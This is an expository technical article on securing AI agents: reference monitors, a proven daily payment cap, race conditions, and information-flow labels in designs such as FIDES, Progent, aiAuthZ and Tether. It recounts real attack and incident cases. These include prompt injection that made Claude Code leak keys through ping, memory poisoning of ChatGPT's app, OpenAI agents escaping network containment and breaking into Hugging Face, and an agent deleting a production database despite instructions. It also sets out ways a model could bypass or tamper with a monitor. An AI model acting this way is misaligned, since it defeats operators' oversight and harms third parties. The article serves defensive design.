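# Trustless enforcement and trusted attestation: which security properties depend on the AI model behaving

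## What does it mean for a guarantee to depend on the model?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and surrounding software carries them out. The model is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and can only write more text. The software acts on some of that text by sending an email, running a command or moving money. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change its software, its rules or the machine it runs on.

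Operators and their customers want guarantees about agents, for instance that an agent will not overspend or leak a file. Often such a guarantee depends entirely on the model behaving well, which developers train and test for but cannot prove. Engineers can also have a separate program check every action against written rules and block what the rules forbid, which can work whatever the model does. Or they can have a chip sign a statement of which software a machine is running, so that someone far away can check it. That statement is evidence about the operator's honesty, but not about how the model will behave. People describe both methods in terms of trust, and it is easy to credit one with what only the other provides.

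### From text to action

*ToolFence* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, describes an agent as a loop. A user makes a request $q$. At step $t$, the model receives a context $h_t$, a text containing $q$ and all the actions and results so far. The model outputs a set $C_t$ of tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to perform actions such as sending an email or a payment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs some subset $E_t \subseteq C_t$ of them. The results go into the next context, and the loop ends when the model outputs a response with no tool calls.

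Suppose an agent does a company's purchasing. It opens an invoice that came by email, and the model writes a line such as "pay 1,150 euros to supplier 17". Money moves only when the controller accepts the line and passes it to the bank. In the crudest agents, $E_t$ equals $C_t$, so the controller carries out every instruction the model writes.

The user's request and the supplier's email reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text the model reads so that the model follows them. *ToolFence* defines injection as the model taking task data as a reason to change its later tool calls or their arguments. Changing an argument can be enough, because a malicious email could get the purchasing agent to pay a real invoice into a different account without the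 agent doing anything that looks odd.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at several universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, describes an attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker hides instructions in a code file. Claude Code reads the file, follows the instructions, opens a file of secret keys and passes the keys to `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and the lookup carries the keys to a server that the attacker controls. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had mistakenly allowed `ping` to run without it.

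### Mistaken, deceived, hostile

A mistaken model gets something wrong even though nobody is trying to mislead it. For example, the purchasing agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) cites a worse case, in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" policy enforcement for writing a rule into the model's instructions and relying only on the model to follow it.

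A deceived model is one that an outsider has steered, usually by prompt injection. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formalises this case with a "parser" and an "oracle". The parser determines which pieces of untrusted text count as instructions and which tool call each one specifies, and the oracle fixes in advance the steps at which the model obeys. The attacker chooses both, so the model can be arbitrarily easy to deceive, but each injected call must still correspond to an instruction in text that the model has read during the session.

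A hostile model's outputs work against the operator without any outsider's prompting, perhaps because training gave it the wrong aims or because somebody planted a backdoor in its parameters. "Hostile" here describes the outputs and implies nothing about feelings or motives. The nearest real case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is an incident at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No external attacker directed them. They were pursuing their evaluation tasks, so it is debatable whether "hostile" is the right word, but the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way.

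The three cases call for different evidence. Testing works fairly well for mistakes, because tomorrow's invoices resemble today's, so an error rate of one in a thousand in tests roughly predicts the error rate in use. It works less well for deception, because an attacker searches for an email that succeeds rather than picking emails at random. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) criticizes the prevailing remedy, training models to ignore injected text, on these grounds, because the security argument for it is probabilistic and assumes an attacker who does not adapt. Testing might fail altogether for a hostile model, which could behave well until the tests are over.

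### The hostile-model test

A designer can avoid having to know which of these cases applies. Take the model out and put in its place an adversary that may output anything at all, at every step, with full knowledge of the rules and of the code that enforces them. If a property of the system still holds, it is model-independent. Write $S[M]$ for the system $S$ with the model $M$ inside it, $P$ for the property, and $A$ for a list of assumptions about everything except the model. Then $P$ is model-independent, given $A$, when

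$$\forall M \;\; \forall r \in \mathrm{Runs}(S[M]): \quad A(r) \Rightarrow P(r).$$

In words: for every model, and every run of the system with that model, the property holds if the assumptions do.

"Every model" includes models that are mistaken or deceived. A model fooled by an email still produces some sequence of outputs, and the adversary could have produced the same sequence, so a result for the hostile case also covers the milder ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adopts this standard. It makes no assumptions about the model's inherent behaviour, calls for arguments that hold across models, and applies the same requirements whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or misaligned aims. An operator can therefore replace the model without redoing the argument.

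A "Pretty Please" rule fails the test because the adversary ignores it. Any promise that the agent will get something done, such as "The agent pays every invoice on time," also fails, because the adversary can output nothing. The guarantees that can pass are mostly prohibitions, and an agent's usefulness always depends on its model.

A safeguard that fails the test can still be useful. Training can make injection succeed less often, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that a robust model reduces some of the burden on other defences. But the evidence for such a safeguard is a measurement, which holds only for the models and attacks measured. An experiment cannot establish that a safeguard passes the test. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small-scale search by an adaptive attacker reached none of 30 targets outside the agent's authority. If those 30 were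 a random sample, a true success rate of just under 10 percent would still produce no successes one time in twenty. The paper's defence, which checks each tool call immediately before it executes, therefore needs an argument from its design as well as the count.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, made this point about "tiger teams", groups that a computer's owners send to break into it. These teams can reveal flaws, but if they fail to break in, the state of the system's security is still unknown. No team was known to have failed. Anderson was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine and write their own programs on it. Designers of the systems then on sale had built their controls to contain accidents. Anderson's panel asked what would hold against a malicious user with legitimate access who runs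 whatever program he likes. The hostile-model test is the same question with the model in place of the user.

### What the guarantee still assumes

$A$ is never empty. Anderson's answer to the malicious user was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program attempts against a list of what its user may do. For agents, the term means a program outside the model that checks every proposed action against the policy, the written rules on which actions and data flows the operator allows. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the ideas to Lampson and to Graham and Denning, and sets three conditions. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that one commercial operating system of the day had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many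 to meet the last condition. According to Anderson, even a perfect monitor is effective only if the system knows who its users are, guards and locks protect the equipment, nobody interferes with the communication lines, and the hardware works.

Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned such experience into eight design principles. Levchenko's lecture slides on computer security, *Principles* (2017), still reproduce their page. Several of the principles help keep $A$ short and believable. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design simple enough to inspect line by line. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted, so a gap in the rules tends to block a legitimate action, which people notice, instead of allowing an illegitimate one, which they may not.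 Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job needs. Open design means not relying on the attacker's ignorance, and the hostile-model test includes the same requirement, since "every model" includes one that has read the rules.

A guarantee's trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an agent's TCB comprises the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model. *AgentCap* (2026), another authorisation system for agents, states the assumptions behind its guarantee. It trusts the policy engine, the gateway through which tool calls pass, the cryptographic keys and the network transport. It also assumes that the policy's author has correctly identified what each task may do. The paper calls the guarantee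 deterministic under these assumptions, meaning that a proposed action reaches a tool only if the policy authorises it. No monitor can determine whether the policy expresses what its author wanted.

$A$ may not include the model's good conduct, explicitly or implicitly, because then every property would pass. Implicit reliance is more dangerous because it can look like a claim about how the system is built. For example, "No action bypasses the monitor" has to be true because a bypass is impossible, not because no model has looked for one yet. In the OpenAI incident, the agents had no direct internet connection, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could send requests to the outside on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the containment was badly built and that the case does not show containment to be hopeless.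 That is logically right, since the assumption was false and the guarantee therefore never applied. But it is limited comfort to a designer, because the assumption covers every shared service the model can reach, and a more capable model is more likely to find the one that breaks it.

The same caution applies when a second language model judges the first one's tool calls. The second model is then part of the TCB, so the designer has to ask what happens if its output is also arbitrary.

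### "Trusted" and "trustless"

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure breaks the guarantee, so "trusted" is closer to a warning than to the praise it is in ordinary speech. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, passes on a suggestion from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". Read this way, the trusted computing base is the list of things a guarantee is vulnerable to. Szabo argues that a designer who assumes a trusted third party has opened a hole that somebody must plug by other means, often at great expense. He concludes that all security protocols have holes, since none is completely free of such assumptions.

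The word "trustless" misleadingly suggests that nobody's conduct matters. Its meaning is clear only when a party is named: a guarantee is trustless towards someone if it holds even when they misbehave. Two questions therefore need separate answers: whose misconduct the guarantee withstands (the model's, the operator's or an outsider's), and what it relies on (correct software, sound hardware or the diligence of other people).

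*AgentCap* withstands a model entirely under an attacker's influence, but it doesn't protect against the operator, who supplies the policy and could rewrite it. Szabo describes a system that protects against the operator instead. The programmer Hal Finney ran a digital-token server on a secure processor card, and users could check remotely which code the card was running, so they no longer had to trust whoever ran the server. They remained vulnerable to the card's manufacturer, but Szabo still counted this as a large gain because the manufacturer had no part in installing or operating the server's code. Either system can accurately be called trustless or full of trust, depending on which party one has in mind.

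A guarantee can also depend on people, as when a manager must approve large payments. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* notes that human reviewers get tired and that an attacker can overwhelm them with requests.

### A purchasing agent with 50,000 euros

Suppose the purchasing agent reads supplier emails and controls an account of 50,000 euros. It can look up customer records, because some orders depend on them, and it runs on a machine that the operator rents from a cloud company. The agent is subject to six requirements, and for each one a designer has to ask whether it would still hold if an adversary replaced the model, who else could break it, and what has to work for it to hold.

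1. The agent pays out at most 2,000 euros per calendar day. Is there any sequence of outputs, however long or strangely timed, that takes a day's total past the limit?
2. It pays only the 40 suppliers that the company has approved. Could the model, or an email it has read, bring about a forty-first?
3. It never sends customer records outside the company. Emails are the obvious way out, but could a payment reference or a web address carry a record as well?
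4. It pays only genuine invoices. Who or what decides that an invoice is genuine, if not the model?
5. Outsiders can verify which software ran. Whose word are they taking when they do, and what would the answer tell them about the next payment?
6. The cloud company cannot see the data. What stands between the data and the people who own the machine and can open its case?

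## How can a fixed rule hold even if the model is hostile?

The purchasing agent may pay out at most 2,000 euros per calendar day. If an adversary replaces the model, only ordinary software is left to enforce this limit, so whether the limit holds must depend on how that software handles each request.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent has paid 600 euros today and the model writes "pay 1,150 euros to supplier 17". So far this is only text.

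The controller parses the model's text into a tool call with a name and typed arguments, such as `pay(supplier=17, amount=1150)`, and discards anything that does not parse. Every later step must use these parsed values. If the monitor and the payment program each parsed the text separately, a hostile model could write "1.150", which one program might interpret as 1.15 euros and the other as 1,150 euros.

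The monitor then compares the call with the policy. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a language for such policies. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, the purchasing agent might have the rule

`allow pay when supplier in approved_list and 0 < amount and amount ≤ 2000`

Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. No language model takes part in the check, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. But a condition can refer only to the arguments of a single call, so this rule would allow thirty payments of 2,000 euros in one day. The monitor must therefore also store a running total. Here the total would be 600 + 1,150 = 1,750 euros, which is within the limit, so the monitor allows the payment.

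When Progent refuses a tool call, by default it sends the model an error message with the reason, so that the agent can try something else. It can also stop the agent or ask the user. Giving a hostile model the reason does not weaken security, because the hostile-model test already assumes that the adversary has read the rules.

After allowing the payment, the monitor adds the amount to the total, and the payment program sends the parsed call to the bank with a credential that the model never receives. Finally, the monitor logs the request and the decision, so that people can find out later what it allowed, although the log itself doesn't prevent anything. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) links the log entries by hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody who can rewrite the whole database can also rebuild the chain undetected, unless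 the operator keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

### What a hostile model does with a gap

Anderson's three conditions were that the monitor checks every action, that nobody can tamper with it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

If some actions escape the check, a hostile model will use them. The agent might have a web browser logged in to the bank, or a command line on a machine where the bank credential sits in a file. Kodathala observed this kind of bypass in two agent runtimes (the software that runs the agent). When their built-in command-line, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside an external monitor, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the monitor. Anderson found the same fault in the Honeywell operating system, which was also far too large to analyse. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory,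 but the operating system performed input and output for the program with that confinement switched off. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

If the model can tamper with the monitor, it can change the rule instead of avoiding it. It could edit a settings file to raise the limit to 50,000, or restart the monitor to reset the total to zero. It could also crash the monitor, if the controller allows actions when the monitor doesn't respond. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, which must withstand it just as an operating system must withstand arbitrary requests from a hostile program. In one of the paper's cases, an attacker used a prompt injection in a document or website to write instructions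 into the "Memories" of ChatGPT's macOS app, which treated them as the user's own preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server inside the web address of an invisible image.

Policies that change during a task raise the same problem. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that answers questions about logical formulas, compares each proposal $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $P'$ allows only calls that $P$ already allows, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. If the operator sets the approver to accept everything, the guarantee no longer holds. The first policy is also a model's output, so it fails the hostile-model test unless a person reviews it or writes fixed rules that take precedence over it. Those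 fixed rules should explicitly forbid payments to suppliers off the list, because Progent applies the model's rules to any call that no fixed rule covers.

Gaps are hard to find in a monitor that is too large, though its size gives the model no new powers. For example, an enormous amount might make the addition overflow and produce a negative result. People can rule out that bug in fifty lines of code, but not in 300,000. Even a fifty-line monitor runs on a large database and operating system, so in practice designers only approximate the condition that the monitor be small enough to check.

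### Proving the cap

Let $s$ be the monitor's record of today's total in euros, starting at 0. For a request to pay the amount $a$, the monitor does the following:

1. It refuses unless $a > 0$ and $s + a \le 2000$.
2. Otherwise it replaces $s$ by $s + a$ and then sends the payment to the bank.

It finishes with one request before it starts on the next. Write $s_n$ for the record after $n$ requests, so that

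$$s_{n+1} = \begin{cases} s_n + a_{n+1} & \text{if } a_{n+1} > 0 \text{ and } s_n + a_{n+1} \le 2000,\\ s_n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

We prove by induction that $s_n \le 2000$ for every $n$. This is true at the start because $s_0 = 0$. Suppose it is true after $n$ requests. If the monitor allows the next request, the new record is at most 2,000, because the monitor has just checked this. If the monitor refuses, the record doesn't change, so it is still at most 2,000. The bound therefore holds after any number of requests.

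The model enters this proof only as the source of the amounts $a_1, a_2, \dots$, and the proof assumes nothing about them. The proof therefore holds for every model, as the hostile-model test requires. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the same approach, representing the AI as an oracle that may return any action of the permitted types.

So far, the theorem covers only $s$, a number in the monitor's memory. To limit actual spending, the designer also needs the amount paid to be no more than $s$. That holds if no money leaves except through the monitor, and if the bank executes each approved payment at most once and for the approved amount. This requirement also explains the condition $a > 0$. Without that condition, the model could request a payment of minus 5,000 euros. The bank would reject it, but $s$ would fall by 5,000, and the monitor would later allow 5,000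 euros too much, even though the theorem about $s$ would still be true.

The order within step 2 matters for the same reason. If the machine crashes after raising $s$ but before contacting the bank, the record is too high, and at worst the monitor later refuses a legitimate payment. If the order were reversed, a crash could leave a real payment uncounted.

### Two payments at once, and midnight

Suppose an agent with a spending limit of 2,000 euros has already spent 1,200, and the model requests two payments of 700 euros in the same turn. If the controller checks them in parallel, each check starts from 1,200, calculates a new total of 1,900, and approves the payment. The agent has then spent 2,600 euros. If each check also stores its own result, the recorded total is 1,900, so the record doesn't show the breach and the monitor would allow another 100 euros.

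The proof failed because it assumed that $s$ stays the same between the check and the update. An operator who tests with one invoice at a time will never notice the fault, but a hostile model can trigger it at any time by writing two calls together. Making the check and the update one indivisible operation, such as a database transaction, fixes the fault. It can return if the operator runs several copies of the monitor to handle more traffic, since two copies with separate totals would allow 4,000 euros a day. Kodathala therefore assumes that all of aiAuthZ's processes share one store for their rate limits.

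A daily limit can also cause trouble around midnight. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 euros at 23:59, the record returns to zero, and the agent pays another 2,000 at 00:01. The rule has held as written, because neither day exceeds its limit. But if the company wanted to limit what it could lose before somebody noticed, it did not intend to allow 4,000 euros in two minutes. The rule might even fail as written if the bank books the earlier payment after midnight, because its statement would then show 4,000 euros on a single day. The policy has to specify whether the time of approval or the time of booking counts, and which clock is used.

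A rolling limit removes the jump. The monitor allows a new payment only if that payment and all those it approved in the preceding 24 hours total at most 2,000 euros. This keeps every 24-hour period within the limit, because the check on the last payment in the period counted all the earlier ones. The monitor now has to store each payment with its time, and its clock becomes part of the trusted computing base. A patient adversary can still empty the account of all 50,000 euros in 25 days without breaking the rule.

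### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies this kind of mechanism can enforce at all. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to violate the policy, a class that includes reference monitors and firewalls. They have no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider showed that they can enforce a policy only if it judges each run of the program separately and also meets two conditions. With $\hat P(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ is acceptable", these are

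$$\neg \hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma: \neg \hat P(\tau\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i: \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i]),$$

where $\tau$ is a finite run, $\tau\sigma$ is the same run continued by $\sigma$, and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. In words, nothing that happens later can make up for a violation, and every violation has already happened after some finite number of steps. Such policies are called safety properties: they say that some bad thing never happens. The cap is one. The bad thing is the payment that takes the total past 2,000, and the monitor can stop the agent just before it.

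"The agent eventually pays every genuine invoice" is not a safety property. The agent might still pay an invoice tomorrow, however long it has gone unpaid, so the monitor never reaches a step where it should intervene. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce a payment deadline. "The agent pays within 30 days" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the agent cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. Schneider makes this point about a guarantee that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A separate program with the power to pay could meet the deadline by settling every open invoice on day 29. The guarantee would then depend on that program,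 which would need its own way to tell genuine invoices from false ones.

Keeping customer records inside the company is difficult for another reason. An email reveals a record if changing the record would have changed the email, but a monitor observes only the run that actually takes place. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading any file, which prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages. Rules that label data by its secrecy apply the same idea more selectively.

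Extra strictness can reduce usefulness, but it never breaks a safety property. Two monitors in a row therefore enforce both of their policies, so the company can keep the supplier list and the cap in separate small programs.

### Where the check sits

The same rule can be easy or hard to get around depending on where the operator enforces it.

| Place of enforcement | Example | What a hostile model needs |
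|---|---|---|
| A convention | A setting that asks programs to send web traffic through a filter | Nothing, since it can ignore the setting |
| The agent's own process | Progent built into the agent as a library | A way to run code there, or a tool that skips the check |
| The operating system kernel | A ban on connecting to unlisted addresses | A flaw in the kernel, or harm through a listed address |
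| A separate machine | aiAuthZ | A flaw in the gateway, or a route around it |
| Absence | No bank credential on the agent's machine | Another program that has the credential and will act for it |

Kodathala argues that permission checks inside a compromised process are compromised along with it. This is right for a programming agent, which can run commands with the privileges of its own process. The claim seems too strong for a purchasing agent whose model can only fill in the arguments of a few tools, because text in an argument cannot rewrite the checking code unless that code has a flaw. Progent can also run as a separate proxy server between the agent and its tools, so its rules do not have to be enforced inside the agent's process.

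A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers every program on the machine, including scripts the model has just written. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places programmable policies for agents at this level. However, the kernel handles files and connections, so it can't distinguish a payment of 1,150 euros from one of 11,500 euros when both are encrypted data going to the same bank. The payment cap therefore has to be enforced where the parsed call is available.

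aiAuthZ puts this check on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials. Every message from a user carries a code that only someone with that user's secret key can compute. It covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a number that is valid only once. By default the gateway rejects messages whose timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds. Each tool call must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway then applies that user's permissions: which tools, with which arguments, and how often. An email claiming that the finance director has approved a payment therefore confers no authority. But if the director has just asked the agent to process the day's invoices, an injected instruction in one of them runs with the director's permissions, and only the limits on arguments and frequency restrain it.

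By default, aiAuthZ returns a verdict and leaves the action to the agent's runtime. That verdict binds a model that can run commands on the same machine only if the machine holds nothing that would let the model act without the gateway. Kodathala provides for this with a credential broker. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real one only after authorising the call, which it then forwards itself. This is probably the best arrangement for the purchasing agent, because the secrets stay on a separate machine and a model that takes over the whole agent host still has no means of paying from it.

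TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scale for such restrictions called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. On this scale, 0 means no enforcement, 1 means conventions, 2 means software that the operator could reconfigure, 3 means irreversible kernel restrictions, and 4 means the capability is absent. The scale conflates whether the operator can loosen a rule with whether the model can, though one has no bearing on the other. A gateway on another host would apparently get a 2 because the operator could reconfigure it, even if no model could get past it. Putting a restriction on a separate machine doesn't guarantee that it is strong, either. The article tentatively gives a 2 to the network boundary in the OpenAI incident, where the only permitted exit was a proxy. The agents were able to run code on that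 proxy because of a previously unknown flaw in it.

### What Tether's proofs cover

The arguments of a payment call specify what it will do, but the text of a shell command (a line that starts programs) often doesn't, because the command may run a script that opens any number of files and connections. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to allow its effects. It executes each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the kernel, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then translates the record into a sequence of abstract actions drawn from eleven kinds, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If every action passes the policy engine's check, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

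The engine and its policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also state theorems and write proofs that a small program, the proof kernel, checks. Some of Tether's theorems are about the policy language in general: adding a permissive rule to a policy cannot undo another rule's denial, no rule can override a policy the author has marked as required, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the engine's record of permissions and data labels unchanged.

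The other theorems concern the 24-rule policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments. They proved that seven invariants hold for every starting state and every finite sequence of abstract actions the policy allows. If the agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its context. Secret data never goes to an outside host, and sensitive data goes only to local hosts and the application's own services. The agent sends nothing to hosts on a blocklist and, if there is an allowlist, contacts no undeclared outside host. Protected system files do not change, apart from listed exemptions. Once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator rights or alter protected files other than caches. A language model wrote the proofs, which is harmless because the proof kernel rejects faulty proofs.

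These theorems are about abstract actions. They don't establish that Tether correctly translates real commands into those actions, and if the translation misses a copy, the engine may approve an upload it should block. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation instead, using randomly generated file operations and an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor. The tests exposed gaps, including one in the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. After three rounds of repairs, the attacking agent's success rate on ten tasks fell from 40 percent to zero. Anderson distrusted this kind of measurement when it came from tiger teams. The guarantee also relies on the host's kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

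Tether does not yet count actions or limit their rate, so its theorems don't cover a daily cap. To add one, its developers would have to include a running total in the engine's state and prove the bound by induction over the sequence of actions, the method they already use for the seven invariants.

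## How can a rule take account of what the model has read?

Suppose the purchasing agent's monitor receives the call `pay(supplier=17, amount=1150)`. The user may have asked for this payment, or may have asked only for a summary of the morning's emails, one of which contained an instruction to pay. The call is the same either way, so a rule based only on the call must allow it in both cases or block it in both. To distinguish the cases, the monitor also needs information about what the model had read when it wrote the call.

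Information-flow control tracks what the model has read. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, computes a label for anything derived from it, and restricts actions according to the labels. Because the labels record where a text came from, the software never has to judge whether the text looks like an attack.

### Labels and joins

An integrity label shows whether an attacker could have influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label shows who may see it. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one request to the next, traces the confidentiality kind to Bell and LaPadula's classic security model and the integrity kind to Biba's. In the simplest version each has two values:

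$$\text{trusted} \sqsubseteq \text{untrusted}, \qquad \text{public} \sqsubseteq \text{secret}.$$

The sign $\sqsubseteq$ means "may flow to". A program may treat trusted data as untrusted, or public data as secret, but not the other way round. The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the lowest label that both may flow to. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels, so trusted $\sqcup$ untrusted is untrusted, and public $\sqcup$ secret is secret. A set of labels with such an order and a join for every pair is roughly what mathematicians call a lattice.

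Each piece of data carries one label of each kind. If the agent combines a customer record (trusted, secret) with a supplier's email (untrusted, public), the result is untrusted and secret. A confidentiality label can also be more specific and list the people allowed to read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists, so if Anna and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

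In an ordinary program, software can follow each variable separately. Nobody can do this reliably inside a language model, where any word of the input may have affected any word of the output. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore take the cautious course in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. They give each output of the model the join of the labels of everything in its context. If $\ell_t$ is the context's label at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the label of the next item the model reads, then

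$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t \sqcup m_t.$$

This label can only rise. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, even if the model ignored the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

### How FIDES works

Tools in FIDES label the results they return, either as a whole or field by field. For example, an email tool can label the body of a message as untrusted but the sender's address as trusted, if the mail server has authenticated the address.

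Before each tool call, a reference monitor written in ordinary code checks the call and its labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A *trusted-action* policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the model wrote the call in a trusted context and the arguments are also trusted. A *permitted-flow* policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

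With these checks alone, an agent that had opened one email could do nothing consequential for the rest of the session. To avoid this, when a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name as an argument in a tool call, and FIDES substitutes the contents after the model writes the call. For example, an agent can forward an email without its model reading it.

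When a model has to read the text, FIDES uses a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the pattern as a privileged model that has the tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. In FIDES, the planning model, which chooses the actions, can send the quarantined model a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable labelled untrusted. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt this answer, but it cannot make the quarantined model send or pay anything.

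Some tasks also require the planning model to see an answer. For example, in "If there is a meeting request in my email, put it in the calendar", the next step depends on what the email contains. The planning model can open a variable, but this raises its context's label. To limit how much the answer can influence its plan, it can first restrict the quarantined model to a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The text-generation software enforces the restriction by excluding any continuation that does not fit. FIDES adds the type to the label, so a policy can allow a consequential call after the planning model has seen an untrusted yes or no, on the grounds that the attacker has influenced the plan by at most one bit.

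A single bit can still cause a large loss if it decides whether a payment happens. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also object that such exceptions are hard to audit, since nobody can tell from a particular run whether an admitted value was harmless or a real leak.

### Paying one invoice

Suppose the user writes, "Pay the invoice that supplier 17 sent this morning." With FIDES, the agent could proceed as follows.

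1. It fetches the email. The body is untrusted, so the planning model sees only the name `#email`.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the total due in `#email`, as a number. The answer goes into `#amount`, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model looks up supplier 17 in the company's supplier file. The file is trusted, so the account number appears in the context without changing its integrity label.
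4. The planning model writes a payment call with that account number and `#amount`. The policy requires a trusted context and a trusted account number but accepts an untrusted amount. The monitor then checks the actual number against the daily cap.

An email announcing that the supplier has changed banks cannot redirect this payment, because only the quarantined model reads the email and its answer can affect only the amount. But whoever wrote the email can choose that amount. If the company owes 1,150 euros and the amount in the email is 2,000, the agent pays 2,000, provided it has paid nothing else that day. The labels correctly show that the amount came from an untrusted source, but the policy allows amounts from untrusted sources. To prevent this, the company needs a trusted source for the amount as well, such as its own record of the order.

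A vaguer request lets the attacker influence more decisions. If the user had written "pay whatever came in this morning", the emails would also determine which suppliers get paid. The quarantined model could be limited to choosing from the list of 40 approved suppliers, so that each choice carries at most $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, but the attacker could still steer a payment to an accomplice on the list.

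The account number can be trusted only if the label on the supplier file is correct. If the agent itself changes the file, FIDES gives the new entry the join of the labels of all its inputs, provided the tool's developer has correctly declared what the tool reads and writes. But if a clerk copies a new account number from a fraudulent email into the file, FIDES still treats the entry as trusted. *AgentCap* acknowledges the same limit for its own checks, which cannot compensate for a source that somebody has wrongly trusted.

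Some tasks leave no safe way to assign the labels. Garby and colleagues attacked their own agent, Randori, in 1,296 runs, and two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had *endorsed* the file, meaning it had relabelled untrusted data as trusted. When the researchers disabled endorsement, the agent resisted the attack but could not do the task even with the genuine file. The genuine and forged files come from the same place, so they get the same label, and the same is true of many genuine and forged invoices.

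### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues state their confidentiality guarantee as *explicit secrecy*. Let $d$ be all the data that the tools can read or write, and write $d_1 =_{\text{pub}} d_2$ if two versions of it agree on everything public. A run of the agent performs some sequence of tool calls. Let $g$ be the overall effect of that sequence on the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every $g$ that can arise from a run on $d_1$ and every $d_2$,

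$$d_1 =_{\text{pub}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{pub}} g(d_2).$$

The definition requires that if the same calls had run on data that differed only in its secrets, all public results would have been the same. This is meant to rule out direct copying of secrets to public places. Read literally, the definition holds each call's arguments fixed, so it does not cover a secret that passes through the model's context into a later argument. The label check does cover this case, because the argument carries the context's label. The program that checks labels can also check past actions, so it can enforce safety properties such as the payment cap.

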